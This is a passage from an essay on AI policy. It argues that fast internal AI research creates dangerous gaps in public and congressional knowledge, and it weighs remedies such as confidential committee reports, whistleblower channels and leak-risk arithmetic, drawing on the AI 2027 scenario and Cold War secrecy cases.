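Speeding up research does not necessarily speed up model improvement by the same factor. In *AI 2027*, about half of normal progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power. If AI quadrupled the first half and left the second unchanged, overall progress would run at (4 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2.5 times the old speed, and the seven-month lag would cover 17.5 months of progress at the old speed. At much higher speeds, even a very short lag would be serious. By August in the scenario, AI has multiplied the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic work by 25. The public hears of Agent-4 about two months after Beijing has learned of the plans for it, and two months of algorithmic work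 at that pace equal 50 at the old one. However, *AI 2027* warns that research this fast would soon run into diminishing returns.

The comparison with the U-2 has another limit, because the plane did much the same job in 1960 as in 1956. Over those 46 months, Congress passed several budgets and the country held two congressional elections without knowing about the flights. A seven-month AI lag might include only one budget and no election, so the U-2 lag took away far more chances to act. The AI lag is dangerous because hearings and votes would take as long as before even when a company works four times as fast, so more would have changed by the time a law passed.

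### Telling legislators more than the rival learns

Pozen argues that officials can make a secret less deep in many ways without revealing its content. One of his remedies is to require them to disclose that they are keeping a secret. The National Security Archive's *What Is Deep Secrecy* (2010) describes this as general rather than specific disclosure, but the Archive was uneasy about how much secrecy his approach would leave in place.

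An AI company could follow the same principle by announcing that an unreleased model had raised its research speed past some agreed level. Legislators would then know to ask for more information. The announcement would also alert any rival that had not known about the speedup, but without revealing how to achieve it.

Kokotajlo wants companies to go much further. Once their models reached certain test scores, companies would publish their best internal results. They would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to models still in internal use, and let employees publicly criticize the company's safety arguments without approval. The public would learn a great deal, but so would foreign governments, and a few of the researchers might be working for them. Kokotajlo accepts that bad actors would learn some things sooner. His plan makes most sense if he is right that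 Beijing will know anyway.

Confidential reports to legislators are the only one of these remedies that could inform Congress before a rival finds out. They are consistent with the argument of the legal scholar Josh Chafetz (2013) that government secrets belong to the whole political community and not to the executive branch. Since the public cannot know them all, he argues, Congress should have a part in deciding what happens to them. His argument does not apply directly to a private company, which has a stronger claim to its research than an agency has to its files. But that claim is limited when the research may endanger other people. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that companies must not use intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information that could help governments and the public reduce the risks of AI.

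Delaney and Acharya want the government to require information about companies' most capable internal models and how they use them. Such a law should name the congressional committees that receive the reports. Otherwise the information might never get past an executive agency, or officials might inform only sympathetic legislators, as they did over Cambodia. Quarterly reports could be too slow, so the law could require a new one whenever the speed doubles or staff begin to use a new model.

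Company reports depend on the company's honesty, and whistleblowers can help check them. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programs and staff interviews likely to be effective, with strong precedent. They write mainly about agreements between countries but note that many of their methods would also work domestically. A whistleblower who goes to a newspaper, like the one in *AI 2027*, informs the rival and Congress at the same time. A protected route to a committee would let Congress hear first. That route should not run through the White House, because a president who had taken part in the secrecy would have a reason to block it.

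Company leaders and officials will object that every new recipient may leak. This is true, but the added risk depends on how many people already know. If each of n people has the same independent chance p of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose p, the chance that any one person who knows the secret leaks it, is 1 percent. If 300 employees know, the chance of a leak is already about 95 percent, and briefing 20 legislators and staff raises it to 96 percent. If only 30 employees know, the same briefing raises it from 26 percent to about 40 percent. The objection is weak for a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, where many people know about the acceleration, but much stronger for a tiny, isolated group. Congress would also be least likely to learn about such a group without a briefing.

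Past cases give some reason to trust legislators. The people who betrayed the atomic bomb, Venona and the Ivy Bells cable tap to Moscow all had access through their work, and none was a member of Congress. Officials also release secrets themselves. The Intercept (2014) claims that most disclosures of secret information in Washington are "pleaks," Pozen's word for something between a leak and an official plant, though the article gives no count to support "most." Officials who give secrets to reporters for political advantage have little credibility when they say that briefing legislators in closed session is too risky.

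The reports can also leave out the code, model weights and training techniques, which a rival would most like to steal and a committee does not need. The committee needs to know that research is accelerating, by how much, and how far people still supervise it. If a member leaked the speed, a rival that had not known it might race harder, but it could not use the number to build a model.
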